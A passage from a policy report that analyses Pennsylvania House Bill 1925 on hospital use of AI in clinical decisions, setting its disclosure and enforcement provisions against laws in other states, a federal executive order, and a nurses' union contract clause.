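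Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1925* (2026), in the version a House committee approved in May, focused on clinical decisions. It would have required hospitals to tell patients when they used AI for such decisions, review each system's performance at least quarterly and certify their compliance every year. It also would have prohibited AI from superseding a human clinician's decision, and hospitals from penalizing a clinician "solely" for exercising independent judgment that differed from an AI recommendation. The House amended the bill again in September before passing it.

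The May version of the bill would have helped most in the case of the nurse who overrode the sepsis alert, although the word "solely" would have given her hospital the same loophole as in the Kaleida proposal. The bill exempted tools for administration and scheduling, so it probably wouldn't have covered the software that calculated that 24 patients needed five nurses, or software that only sent paperwork to insurers. A camera that predicted falls might have counted as a clinical tool, but the bill wouldn't have required the hospital to keep its sitters.

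The bill also relied on the state for enforcement. The health department could have fined a hospital up to $10,000 for each knowing violation and $5,000 for each negligent one, up to a total of $250,000 a year. That limit is less than the annual wages of three full-time nurses at $50 an hour. The bill let the department seek a court injunction and let only the attorney general sue under the state's consumer protection law. It didn't provide back pay for a nurse who had lost her job, which an arbitrator could award. A nurse covered by both the law and a contract could report the hospital to the state and file a grievance for back pay.

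Business groups' objections to the bill would apply even more strongly to contracts. In *Oppose H.B. 1925*, a memo to House members for the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry, Riggleman (2026) acknowledged that the sponsor had improved the bill but criticized it for creating a separate AI framework for one industry in one state. Union contracts can create a separate framework for each hospital, and Allegheny Health Network could end up with different AI rules at Allegheny General and West Penn. That would make the network's software harder to manage, though the network already handles different pay and staffing rules at each hospital.

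In a Morning Brew survey of 277 health care workers, 83% said AI needed more regulation. National Nurses United is pursuing legislation as well as contract terms, according to LaborPress.

### Other states and the federal government

Several states already have narrower laws in force. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label clinical messages written to patients by generative AI, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them. Another California law, also in effect since then, bars health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and Oregon prohibits AI systems from using the title "nurse."

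These laws mainly protect patients from deception and automated denials. They still allow a hospital to replace a sitter with a camera or a utilization review nurse with software. The California law on denials may preserve some work for clinicians at insurance companies, but it doesn't require a hospital to employ nurses to dispute their decisions.

President Trump has tried to limit such laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Pennsylvania legislators held their hearing on House Bill 1925 the following week. *House Communications & Technology Committee holds hearing on bill to establish guardrails*, from the Democratic majority in the Pennsylvania House, presented the hearing as a case for state regulation despite the federal push against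 it.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026. The threat of a lawsuit could still discourage legislators from passing new rules.

The order doesn't apply to the nurses' contract, a private agreement that courts enforce under federal labor law. A statute that overrode only state AI laws would also leave the contract in place. The clause covers far fewer people than House Bill 1925 would have, but it is already in force, and the hospital can't drop it before October 2029 without the union's consent.
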